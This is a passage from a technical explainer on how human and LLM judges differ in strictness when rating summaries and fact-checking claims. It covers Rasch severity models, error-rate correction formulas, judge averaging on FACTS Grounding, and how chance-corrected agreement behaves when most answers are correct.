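| Reference summary about a military plane, with missing context | 1.7 | 3.4 |

An average of 3.8 means at most three of the five crowd workers gave the accurate, well-written summary a 5. The workers were stricter than the experts on the accurate summaries and more lenient on the faulty ones, so a single offset would describe the difference between the two groups poorly. They also gave the repetitive summary a lower consistency score than the one with the factual error, apparently because they treated bad style as inaccuracy.

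The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the contrast, but across the whole dataset, the correlation between the crowd workers' and experts' average scores was close to zero. The crowd workers also gave similar ratings on all four dimensions, which suggests a halo effect. They agreed with each other moderately well, but evidently they weren't rating the same qualities as the experts.

Crowd workers sometimes mark errors that aren't there and sometimes miss real ones. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts checked a sample of the passages that crowd workers had marked as errors and found that slightly over half contained none. The researchers suspect that workers marked information they couldn't quickly find in a long source. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues found that when three crowd workers all called a text consistent, the original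 label and the researchers' corrected label were both "inconsistent" 37.9% of the time.

### How ties at the top limit correlation

A judge that gives all 1,600 summaries different scores cannot correlate perfectly with the experts, even if it puts the summaries in perfect order, with every faulty one below every sound one. The experts' averages tie at 5 for 81.6% of the summaries, so about two thirds of all pairs are ties (0.816² ≈ 0.67). The judge scores the summaries in these pairs differently, which lowers its correlation with the experts. Even if no other pairs are tied, its Kendall's tau-b is only √0.33, or about 0.58, and its Spearman's rho is √(1 − 0.816³), or about 0.68. To score higher, the judge would also have to give most of the summaries the same top rating. G-Eval breaks a judge's ties by weighting ratings by their probabilities, but the experts' ties remain.

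The problem can be worse within a single system. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that GPT-4 gave a 5 for consistency to all 100 summaries by one system, Unified-ext-abs, which made it impossible to compute a correlation. Experts gave the same system an average of 4.96, so GPT-4's average was only 0.04 points higher, though the paper presents the result as an extreme case of GPT-4's generosity.

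### Language models on the same summaries

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports how often several LLM judges gave each rating. The means, offsets and skewness in the next table were calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Evaluator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Offset | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 89% | 4.67 | | −2.7 |
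| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 97% | 4.95 | +0.28 | −6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 4% | 9% | 27% | 58% | 4.35 | −0.32 | −1.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 2% | 3% | 19% | 37% | 39% | 4.08 | −0.59 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 6% | 13% | 50% | 31% | 4.06 | −0.61 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12% | 9% | 44% | 34% | 3.98 | −0.69 | −0.9 |

All six evaluators' ratings skew left, including those of GPT-4o, the strictest, so left skew alone doesn't show that an evaluator is lenient. The amount of skew is more useful here because all the evaluators rated the same summaries. Ranking them by amount of skew gives almost the same order as ranking them by mean rating.

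The experts and GPT-4o also have nearly the same standard deviation (0.96 and 1.00), although their ratings are distributed very differently. The experts treated consistency almost as a yes-or-no question, giving sound summaries a 5 and faulty ones usually a 2. GPT-4o gave 44% of the summaries a 4, a rating the experts hardly used. Counting those 4s as 5s would raise its mean to 4.42 and shrink its offset from −0.69 to −0.25, so the 4s account for almost two thirds of its apparent strictness.

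GPT-4o gave even fewer top ratings for fluency, awarding a 5 to 3% of the summaries, while the experts gave a 5 to 88%. Factual errors can't explain that gap. When the researchers included a few rated examples in the prompt, the judges' distributions moved closer to the human ones, which also suggests that some of the strictness comes from how the judges use the scale.

### The many-facet Rasch model

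An offset measures strictness in points, and points are a poor unit near the end of a scale. If nearly every summary deserves a 5, a strict rater and a lenient one will have similar averages. The many-facet Rasch model addresses this by estimating severity together with the quality of the texts. For a rating scale with several dimensions, it is

ln[ P(c + 1) / P(c) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

where P(c) is the probability that the rater gives the score c. The left side is the log-odds of the next higher score against the current one. On the right, θ is the quality of the text, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is the severity of the dimension (how hard it is to get a high score on it), and τ(c) is the threshold between c and c + 1. All four are in the same unit, the logit.

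For example, suppose a summary has a quality of 1, consistency has a severity of −0.5, and the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A lenient rater has a severity of −0.5 and a strict one a severity of 1. For the step from 4 to 5, the lenient rater's log-odds are 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a 5 is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as a 4. The strict rater's log-odds are 1 − 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so a 5 is only 0.37 times as likely as a 4. Working through all four steps gives these probabilities:

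| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.0% | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 4.48 |
| Strict | 1.8% | 13.2% | 35.9% | 35.9% | 13.2% | 3.46 |

The raters differ in severity by 1.5 logits, which changes the expected score for this summary by about one point. For a much better summary, with a quality of 4, the expected scores are 4.97 and 4.87, so the same difference in severity changes the score by only 0.1 points. On a dataset like SummEval, where most summaries score near the top for consistency, a small gap between raters' scores can therefore hide a large difference in severity.

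The version of the model above assumes that all raters share the same thresholds on every dimension. That can't be quite right for SummEval, because the experts gave a 4 for coherence 20% of the time but almost never for consistency. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality they want to measure, and don't adjust the model to remove it.

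### Seventeen open-weight judges

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to SummEval twice, once to the human ratings and once to ratings from 17 open-weight language models. The language models had only 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current ones. Each judge received the article, one summary and the criterion for one dimension, and returned a single number without any reasoning.

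The researchers first compared the two sets of quality estimates:

| Human raters | Judges | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | All 17 | 0.37 |
| All eight | Seven with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 |
| Three experts | Seven with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.69 |

Dropping the ten smallest judges barely raised the correlation, but also dropping the crowd workers raised it by 0.28, so much of the apparent disagreement between people and models came from the crowd ratings. However, the model combines all four dimensions into one quality estimate for each summary, so 0.69 does not measure how well the judges check facts.

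Cong and colleagues note that people and models used the five scores with different frequencies, but they don't publish those frequencies or the severity estimates. Severity estimates from the two separate fits wouldn't show which group is stricter, because the researchers centred each panel's severities on zero. A panel of 17 very strict judges would therefore have the same average severity as a panel of 17 lenient ones. The researchers also fitted one model to all the ratings together, which could have shown which group is stricter, but they used it only to check other results.

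They were mainly interested in what the model fails to predict. For each summary and dimension, they calculated the residual hardness, which is the absolute difference between each rater's actual and expected score, averaged over the panel. If the lenient and strict raters in the example above both gave the first summary a 3, their scores would be 1.48 and 0.46 points from the expected ones, so the residual hardness would be 0.97. A case counted as hard if its residual hardness was above the panel's median.

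| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for models | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% | +23.9 |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% | −0.1 |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% | −1.4 |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% | −22.5 |

Half of each panel's cases are hard by definition, so the percentages only compare dimensions within a panel. The first row shows that the language models' ratings differed most from their own expected scores on consistency, not that the models rate consistency more erratically than people do. Across all dimensions, the typical prediction error was slightly smaller for the language models' ratings (0.83 points) than for people's (0.89).

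The difference for consistency was still 26.2 points when the researchers compared only the experts with the seven larger judges, and 18.0 when they left out raters who fitted the model poorly. Some of it may come from the model's assumption that each judge has a single severity across all dimensions. If one judge gives nearly everything a 5 for consistency and another prefers 4s, but their habits differ on the other dimensions, the model can't capture both patterns. When Cong and colleagues added a separate term for each combination of judge and dimension, the correlation between the two panels' residual hardness remained weak (a rho of 0.12), but they don't report whether consistency remained unusually hard for the language models.

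### Did the experts miss errors?

The models' consistency ratings could be noisy, or some models could be giving lower scores for errors that people overlooked. Residual hardness can't distinguish between these explanations because it ignores whether a rating was higher or lower than expected.

Some of the evidence points to noise. Cong and colleagues found that the hardest cases tended to be those on which the judges disagreed. If all the judges had caught the same errors, they would have agreed, although they would also have disagreed if only the stronger judges had caught them. Extractive summaries were also hard more often for the models than for people (51.8% versus 38.9% across all four dimensions), and copied sentences contain few factual errors to catch. In the 2023 study of GPT-4, the model sometimes lowered a score for reasons unrelated to the dimension it was supposed to rate.

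Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven mostly larger judges on SummEval with a related statistical model. They estimated how much of the variation in each judge's quality estimates reflected real differences between summaries rather than uncertainty in the estimates. For six of the seven judges, this share was lowest on consistency. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.55 on consistency and 0.89 to 0.91 on the other dimensions. Noisy ratings could explain the low share, but so could ratings crowded at the top, because the statistical model can't separate summaries that all get a 5. GPT-4o, which gave far fewer 5s than the experts in the other study, reached 0.91 on consistency.

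The evidence that raters miss errors comes mostly from other datasets. Nahum and colleagues took samples from four of the datasets in TRUE and had two experts recheck the labels that a group of language models disputed. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. In the summarization dataset, the models disputed 39.4% of the labels and 16.9% turned out to be wrong, so when the two disagreed, the original labels were right more often than the models. But people do miss inconsistencies. When the two experts discussed their own disagreements, 69.3% of the changes went from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one expert had found a problem that the other hadn't. For SummEval, Nahum and colleagues used the expert ratings as the standard, so their work can't show whether those ratings contain errors.

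We can use the rating frequencies to estimate roughly how many errors the experts would have to have missed to explain GPT-4o's lower ratings. When the experts found an error, they usually gave a 2, three points below full marks. To explain GPT-4o's whole offset of −0.69, they would have to have missed errors in about 23% of the summaries, roughly twice the share of ratings in which they marked one. That seems unlikely. If we count GPT-4o's 4s as 5s, the offset shrinks to −0.25, and missed errors in about 8% of the summaries would explain it. This is within the range that Nahum and colleagues found elsewhere. GPT-4o therefore plausibly both tends to avoid top ratings and correctly identifies some errors that the experts overlooked.

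Re-annotating SummEval could test this. Researchers could mix summaries that all three experts gave a 5 and a strong judge gave a 3 or less with summaries that the experts and the judge all gave a 5. New experts, who wouldn't see the earlier scores, would then check each statement against the article and list any it didn't support. If the first group had many more confirmed errors than the second, the judge was catching real mistakes. If the error rates were similar, the judge's low ratings were mostly noise or a stricter use of the scale.

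The second group is essential because a closer search tends to find more errors in any group of summaries. *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, compared three ways for people to look for errors, and each exposed unfaithful summaries that the other two had missed. The researchers also had to remove false alarms from one set of labels. If researchers rechecked only the summaries that a judge had marked down, they would probably find some errors and might wrongly credit the judge with noticing them.

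## Yes-or-no fact checkers that misjudge error rates in opposite directions

Much of GPT-4o's apparent strictness on SummEval came from giving summaries a 4 where the experts gave a 5. A checker that can only label claims supported or unsupported has no such intermediate rating. Its strictness is how much support it requires before accepting a claim. As a checker becomes stricter, it wrongly flags more supported claims but misses fewer unsupported ones.

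### How the threshold sets the reported error rate

Researchers usually count a score of 0.5 or more from a dedicated model such as MiniCheck as "supported". Raising that threshold to 0.8 would catch more unsupported claims but also flag more supported ones. An LLM judge that prints only a verdict has no visible threshold, but users can still count both kinds of mistake by comparing its verdicts with human labels.

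Let e be the actual share of unsupported claims, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The error rate it reports is

r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. A checker that accepts 90% of supported claims and catches 60% of unsupported ones flags 90 supported and 60 unsupported claims, for an estimated error rate of 15%. A stricter checker that accepts 60% of supported claims and catches 90% of unsupported ones flags 360 supported and 90 unsupported claims, for an estimated error rate of 45%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%, so they would tie on a leaderboard that uses this measure.

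| Actual error rate | Reported by the 90/60 checker | Reported by the 60/90 checker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% | 65% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% |

The 90/60 checker overstates low error rates and understates high ones. Judged by its offset, it is strict on accurate texts and lenient on inaccurate ones, although its threshold stays the same. When the actual error rate is 20%, it reports the correct rate even though it misses two in five unsupported claims, because those misses and the supported claims it wrongly flags each make up 8% of all claims.

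### Five evaluators on LLM-AggreFact

Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced LLM-AggreFact, a standard test for such checkers, in *MiniCheck* (2024). It combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The claims come from sources such as news summaries, meeting summaries, chatbot answers and Wikipedia. The researchers also trained the small MiniCheck models on synthetic examples created with GPT-4, including realistic errors. The best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

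Godbole and Jia tested three MiniCheck models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo on this benchmark. They split one dataset, RAGTruth, into its four parts, for a total of 14 datasets. The two best evaluators, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%) but often flagged different claims. On five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both.

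Low overlap doesn't by itself mean that two checkers differ in strictness. Two 90/60 checkers that made their mistakes independently would share only 18% of their flags at an actual error rate of 10%, because most of the flags would be false alarms on different claims. Overlap was indeed lower on the datasets with few unsupported claims. The two kinds of mistake are more informative:

| Dataset | Evaluator | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
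|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | GPT-4-turbo | 53.1% | 31.5% | 60.8% |
| ExpertQA | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 66.8% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | GPT-4-turbo | 40.7% | 3.7% | 68.5% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 62.7% | 25.1% | 68.8% |

On ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68.5% of supported claims and caught 53.1% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53.2% of supported claims and caught 66.8% of unsupported ones. If 20% of the claims were unsupported, the estimated error rate would be 36% with GPT-4-turbo and 51% with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

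An evaluator's strictness can also vary between systems within a dataset. In ExpertQA, people found 20.3% of claims unsupported for a system that retrieved documents before answering and 22.1% for one that looked for sources afterwards. GPT-4-turbo labeled 9.8% of claims unsupported for the first system and 52.8% for the second, so no single threshold would correct both figures.

TofuEval-MediaSum contains interview summaries written by six systems. Godbole and Jia measured the room for improvement as the lowest error rate among the systems, which was 18.6% based on human judgments. The estimate was 6.3% using GPT-4-turbo (12.3 points too low) and 29.7% using MiniCheck-RoBERTa (11.2 points too high). A developer who relied on GPT-4-turbo might conclude that the task was nearly solved.

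The lowest error rate GPT-4-turbo reported for any of the six systems was 6.3%, for a system whose actual rate was 19.2%. Part of that gap comes from choosing the lowest of six rates, which tends to select the system whose error rate the evaluator underestimates most. Averaged over all six systems, GPT-4-turbo understated the error rate by 8.4 points.

### Whole responses and rankings

These figures are for single claims, mostly sentences. Many benchmarks count a response as accurate only if every claim in it holds, which usually enlarges the checker's error. If responses have five independent claims each and 10% of claims are unsupported, 41% of responses contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.9⁵). A checker that flags 15% of claims would fail 56% of responses, so its 5-point overestimate grows to 15 points. One that flags 45% of claims would fail 95% of responses, and its overestimate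 would grow from 35 points to 54.

In real data, a response often contains several errors, and a checker's mistakes can cancel out. If the checker misses an unsupported claim but wrongly flags a supported one in the same response, it still correctly fails the response. On TofuEval-MediaSum, the largest error in an estimated rate was nevertheless about twice as big for whole summaries as for claims. GPT-4-turbo understated one system's claim error rate by 12.9 points and its summary error rate by 29.8.

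Because the offsets varied from system to system, they could also distort rankings. Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on eight datasets and counted a mistake when an evaluator found a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't show, or missed one that they did. GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about a fifth. Only MiniCheck-RoBERTa reversed the direction of a significant difference, and it did so for just one pair.

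### Copied words and scattered evidence

Godbole and Jia traced some of this variation to the wording of the claims. They measured the share of each claim's two-word sequences that also appeared in the document. Evaluators rejected more supported claims when this share was low and missed more unsupported claims when it was high. The first error is the bias against paraphrase that may also have affected the FactPICO scores. In summaries and long answers, evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document. The same threshold is therefore stricter on a system that rephrases its source than on one that copies it and changes a detail.

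The other bias comes from scoring a claim against separate chunks of a long document, as AlignScore does. A claim that combines facts from two chunks may have full support in neither. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B can read whole documents, so Godbole and Jia could run it with and without 500-token chunks and compare the results on documents of more than 500 words:

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted, whole document | Supported claims accepted, chunks | Unsupported claims caught, whole document | Unsupported claims caught, chunks |
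|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 91.6% | 83.8% | 52.5% | 60.2% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia) | 84.4% | 63.3% | 86.5% | 90.6% |

With the same model and threshold, chunking made the checker stricter on both datasets. Balanced accuracy barely changed on TofuEval-MediaSum (72.1% and 72.0%), but on WiCE it fell from 85.5% to 76.9%, because the increase in supported claims wrongly rejected was much larger than the increase in unsupported claims caught.

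### Two ways to correct the error rate

If people label some of the claims, users can correct a checker's reported error rate. One method is to move the threshold until the checker reports the same error rate on those claims as people do. The other is to keep the threshold, estimate c and f from the labelled claims, and solve the equation for the actual rate:

e = (r − f) / (c − f)

This gives (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 10% for the 90/60 checker in the example and (0.45 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 10% for the 60/90 checker. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

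Godbole and Jia tried both methods with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth, which contains texts by six language models. They used the labels for one model's texts to correct the estimated error rates of the other five, and repeated this with each model in turn. The table shows how far the estimates were from the actual error rates on average, in percentage points.

| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Solving for the rate | Threshold tuned to the error rate | Threshold tuned to balanced accuracy |
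|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| MARCO (questions) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp (business data) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the threshold to the error rate worked best on all four parts. Tuning it to balanced accuracy made the estimates worse, because that measure gives the few unsupported claims as much total weight as the many supported ones. A threshold that catches a few more unsupported claims can then score higher even if it flags many more supported ones.

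Threshold tuning needs a checker that returns a score, and it balances the two kinds of mistake at only one actual error rate. If the 90/60 checker had been tuned on a system with 20% errors, it would report 12.5% for a system with 5% and 35% for one with 50%. In the RAGTruth test, calibrating on GPT-4's Yelp texts, where only 3.5% of claims were unsupported, still left an error of 19.4 points for one of the other models. The test covered only new systems with the same kind of source text, so it doesn't show that a threshold tuned on news would work on business data.

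Solving for the rate failed mainly when the labelled texts contained few errors. In GPT-3.5-turbo's news summaries, people found only 0.8% of claims unsupported, so the estimate of c depended on very few claims. When Godbole and Jia calibrated on those summaries, the corrected rates for the other models were off by 65.6 points on average, compared with 4.5 without correction. When they calibrated on summaries from any of the four Llama and Mistral models instead, the average error on the same news articles was at most 2.4 points.

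The formula is also accurate only if c and f stay the same on new data. Suppose the 90/60 checker wrongly flags 15% of a new system's supported claims instead of 10%, perhaps because that system paraphrases more. At an actual error rate of 10%, the checker flags 19.5% of claims, and the formula adjusts this to 19%. Dividing by c − f, which is 0.5 here, doubles any such error in the share of claims flagged, and a smaller c − f would enlarge it more.

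*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes two judges that graded biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, Mistral Large, c − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where the judge may have been no better than chance. With a gap like this, applying the same c and f to both models can give a confident result with the wrong sign, as it did in Fiedler's tests for a comparison where the true difference was positive.

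Fiedler found an alternative called PPI++ more stable. It takes the error rate that people found in a labelled sample of each system's texts and adjusts it using the difference between the error rates the judge reports on all the texts and on the sample. For example, if people find a 12% error rate in the sample, while the judge reports 20% there and 18% on all the texts, an adjustment at half weight gives 12% + 0.5 × (18% − 20%) = 11%. The drawback is that people must label some texts from every system.

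If a judge never reports an error, no formula can correct its reported error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the actual rate unless people check independently. There may be no errors, or the judge may miss them all, in which case c and f are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

### Checkers of 2026

Newer checkers have the same problem. The best evidence comes from *GauntletScore*, in which Hobbs and Hinson (2026) test a commercial checker that their own company sells. The checker combines three unnamed models. Readers A and B are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, and Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 LLM-AggreFact claims, the three models' balanced accuracies were within two points of each other. The last column is calculated from the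 two rates beside it.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy | Reported error rate if 10% are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 16% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% | 17% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 26% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 24% |

Hobbs and Hinson also publish both rates and the number of claims for each dataset in the full test set, which is enough to work out the error rates that three of the checkers would have reported:

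| Dataset | Actual error rate | Reader A | Reader B | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 8% | 13% | 13% | 21% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 10% | 6% | 5% | 10% |
| ExpertQA | 20% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 24% | 13% | 13% | 20% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 49% | 49% | 38% | 60% |
| WiCE | 69% | 61% | 57% | 73% |
| REVEAL | 77% | 63% | 65% | 66% |

Readers A and B overstated the error rate on RAGTruth and ExpertQA and matched or understated it on the other nine datasets. On TofuEval-MediaSum, Reader A understated it by 11 points, more than GPT-4-turbo's average of 8.4 on the benchmark's development set. GauntletScore was almost exactly right on AggreFact-CNN, but only because its mistakes cancelled out, as the 90/60 checker's did at a 20% error rate. It missed 24 of the 57 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 25 supported ones.

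Some recent general-purpose models are far stricter when they judge claims true or false without a source document. In *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 68 to 70% of true claims false. Their balanced accuracies were 0.62 and 0.63, which implies that they caught over 90% of false claims. If 10% of claims were false, their labels would give an error rate of about 70%.

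Strictness does the most harm where errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested checkers that look for made-up references in bibliographies, where perhaps 2% of entries are invented. The language models' false alarm rates ranged from 5% to 70%. At that rate of invented entries, one in six flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the better models, would be correct, compared with one in 35 to 39 from some of the worst open-weight models. Letting a model search several databases raised its catch rate to between 97 and 99%, compared with 82% for a conservative rule-based checker, but its false alarm rate was about nine times as high. The model tended to flag an entry whenever any one database had no match.

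### Averaging judges in FACTS Grounding

The rule for combining several verdicts also acts as a threshold. Flagging a text when any check fails is stricter than flagging it only when checks agree. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two readers agree. It accepts more supported claims than Reader C but catches slightly fewer unsupported ones.

FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's leaderboard for answers based on a supplied document, averages its judges instead. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge passes a response only if everything in it that needs support has it, and a system's score is the average of the three pass rates. A response that two of the three judges pass therefore counts as two thirds of a success. (Only a unanimous vote disqualifies a response for not answering the request.)

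The researchers chose a prompt for each judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels for about 400 responses, 13% of which contained something unsupported. The prompt strongly affected strictness, as GPT-4o's results show. The last column is calculated from the other two and the 13%.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly failed | Reported failure rate |
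|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Label each sentence | 47% | 12% | 16% |
| Label each sentence, "very strict" | 68% | 17% | 24% |
| The same, with a double-check | 82% | 39% | 45% |

Jacovi and colleagues picked the "very strict" prompt for GPT-4o because it had the best macro-F₁, which, like balanced accuracy, gives both labels equal weight. With the prompts they picked, Gemini 1.5 Pro would fail about 10% of the labelled responses, Claude 17% and GPT-4o 24%. The order was the same on the leaderboard, where, across nine systems and the public half of the prompts, Gemini passed 84% of responses on average, Claude 78% and GPT-4o 68%.

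Averaging judges' scores helps when the judges' makers also have models in the evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues found that models scored their own outputs 3.23% higher on average, and averaging three judges cuts that advantage to a third. But an average of strict and lenient judges is accurate only if their errors cancel. On the labelled responses, the three judges' average failure rate would be 17%, four percentage points above the human rate.

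The second version, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. They were tested on a new set of 320 labelled responses, and the share each model failed can be calculated from its published precision and recall. People found 21% of the responses unsupported, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 23% and GPT-5 failed 36%, an average of 30%. GPT-5 had failed 12% with the first version's slightly different prompt.

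These rates also limit how high a system can score. The two judges passed 83% and 73% of the responses that people considered fully supported. If these rates held for every system, a system that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in December 2025, at 74.2%, so it may have had much less room for improvement than its score suggests. The limit would be higher if some of the responses the judges failed contained real errors that the human raters missed.

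## Grading with and without the correct answer or source at hand

The information a judge receives can affect its strictness as much as the wording of its instructions can. A judge can compare a response with the correct answer if it is given one, but otherwise has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Thirteen judges with the answer key

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) studied the easier case, in which judges have the correct answers, using models that are now old. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 judges marked each answer correct or incorrect. Eleven of the judges were language models, which received the question, the answer and a list of acceptable reference answers. The other two were string-matching rules, such as "contains", which accepts any response that includes a reference answer. Three people who marked a sample of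 answers matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average, so the human marks are an unusually reliable standard.

The researchers measured agreement with Scott's pi, which resembles Cohen's kappa but computes chance agreement from the two raters' pooled label frequencies. The offsets below are in percentage points and are calculated from the published scores. On average, people marked 69.8% of answers as correct.

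| Judge | Scott's pi | Average score | Offset | Leniency estimate | Spearman's rho, ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 72.4% | +2.7 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 68.6% | −1.2 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 79.8% | +10.1 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 74.5% | +4.8 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| "Contains" rule | 0.64 | 55.0% | −14.8 | | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 83.0% | +13.3 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
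| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 71.8% | +2.1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but it overstated the accuracy of the models it graded by 13 points on average and by 26 points for one of them. A judge's score can differ from people's by at most the share of answers on which they disagree, so 80% agreement allows a difference of up to 20 points. For Llama 3 8B's average overstatement to reach 13 points, more than four in five of its disagreements with people must have been wrong answers that it accepted.

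Scott's pi separates the judges better than percentage agreement does, but it doesn't measure strictness either. Mistral 7B was 10 points too lenient and the "contains" rule was 15 points too strict, yet they had almost the same pi, and both ranked the nine models in nearly the same order as people did. Gemma 2B had a small offset only because large errors cancelled out, with one model scored 17 points too high and another 16 points too low.

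### What the leniency estimates measure

To estimate leniency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P꜀ and otherwise guesses, marking the answer correct with probability P₊. They took a P₊ above 0.5 as a sign of leniency. Their estimates of P₊ were 0.19 for one of the 11 language models and between 0.69 and 0.99 for the other ten.

However, 0.5 is the wrong dividing line if leniency means scoring higher than people do. If people mark a share s of the answers correct, the judge's score under this model is s × P꜀ + (1 − P꜀) × P₊, and subtracting s gives

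offset = (1 − P꜀) × (P₊ − s)

A judge is therefore lenient only if P₊ is greater than s. People accepted 0.70 of the answers, and GPT-4 Turbo's P₊ is almost the same at 0.69, so its guesses barely change the average. Its actual score was slightly lower than theirs.

The offset therefore changes with the share of correct answers, as it does for the yes-or-no fact checkers. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a P₊ of 0.82, scored one model 14 points higher than people did (they gave it 56.5%) but scored GPT-4 Turbo 2.5 points lower (they gave it 91.5%).

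The published estimates don't always fit the published scores. For six of the judges, the formula predicts the actual average offset to within about a point, but for the other five it is off by 5 to 21 points. The fit is worst for JudgeLM, whose P₊ of 0.19 would make it 16 points too strict, but it scored eight of the nine models higher than people did. A P₊ of about 0.85 would fit, so the 0.19 may be a mistake. The offsets are safer to use because they don't depend on an assumption about how a judge guesses.

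### Why kappa falls when most answers are correct

A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones agrees with people 90% of the time, whatever share of the answers is correct. Its chance-corrected agreement, however, depends heavily on that share.

| Answers that are correct | Exact agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | "Incorrect" verdicts that are right |
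|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 70% | 90% | 56% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 76% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 82% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 32% |

When 90% of answers are correct, two raters who both say "correct" most of the time will agree on three quarters of them by chance. Only agreement on the remaining quarter is evidence of skill, and the judge's errors make up much of that quarter. As the last column shows, in every 100 answers the judge rejects nine of the ten wrong ones but also nine correct ones, so half its "incorrect" verdicts are mistaken.

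A low kappa can therefore result from a set of answers that are mostly right or mostly wrong, as well as from a poor judge, so comparing kappas across datasets is risky. Within one dataset, though, kappa can help identify a judge that approves nearly everything. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on faulty computer programs. They often accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback were valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with people 89% of the time but have a kappa of 0.25.

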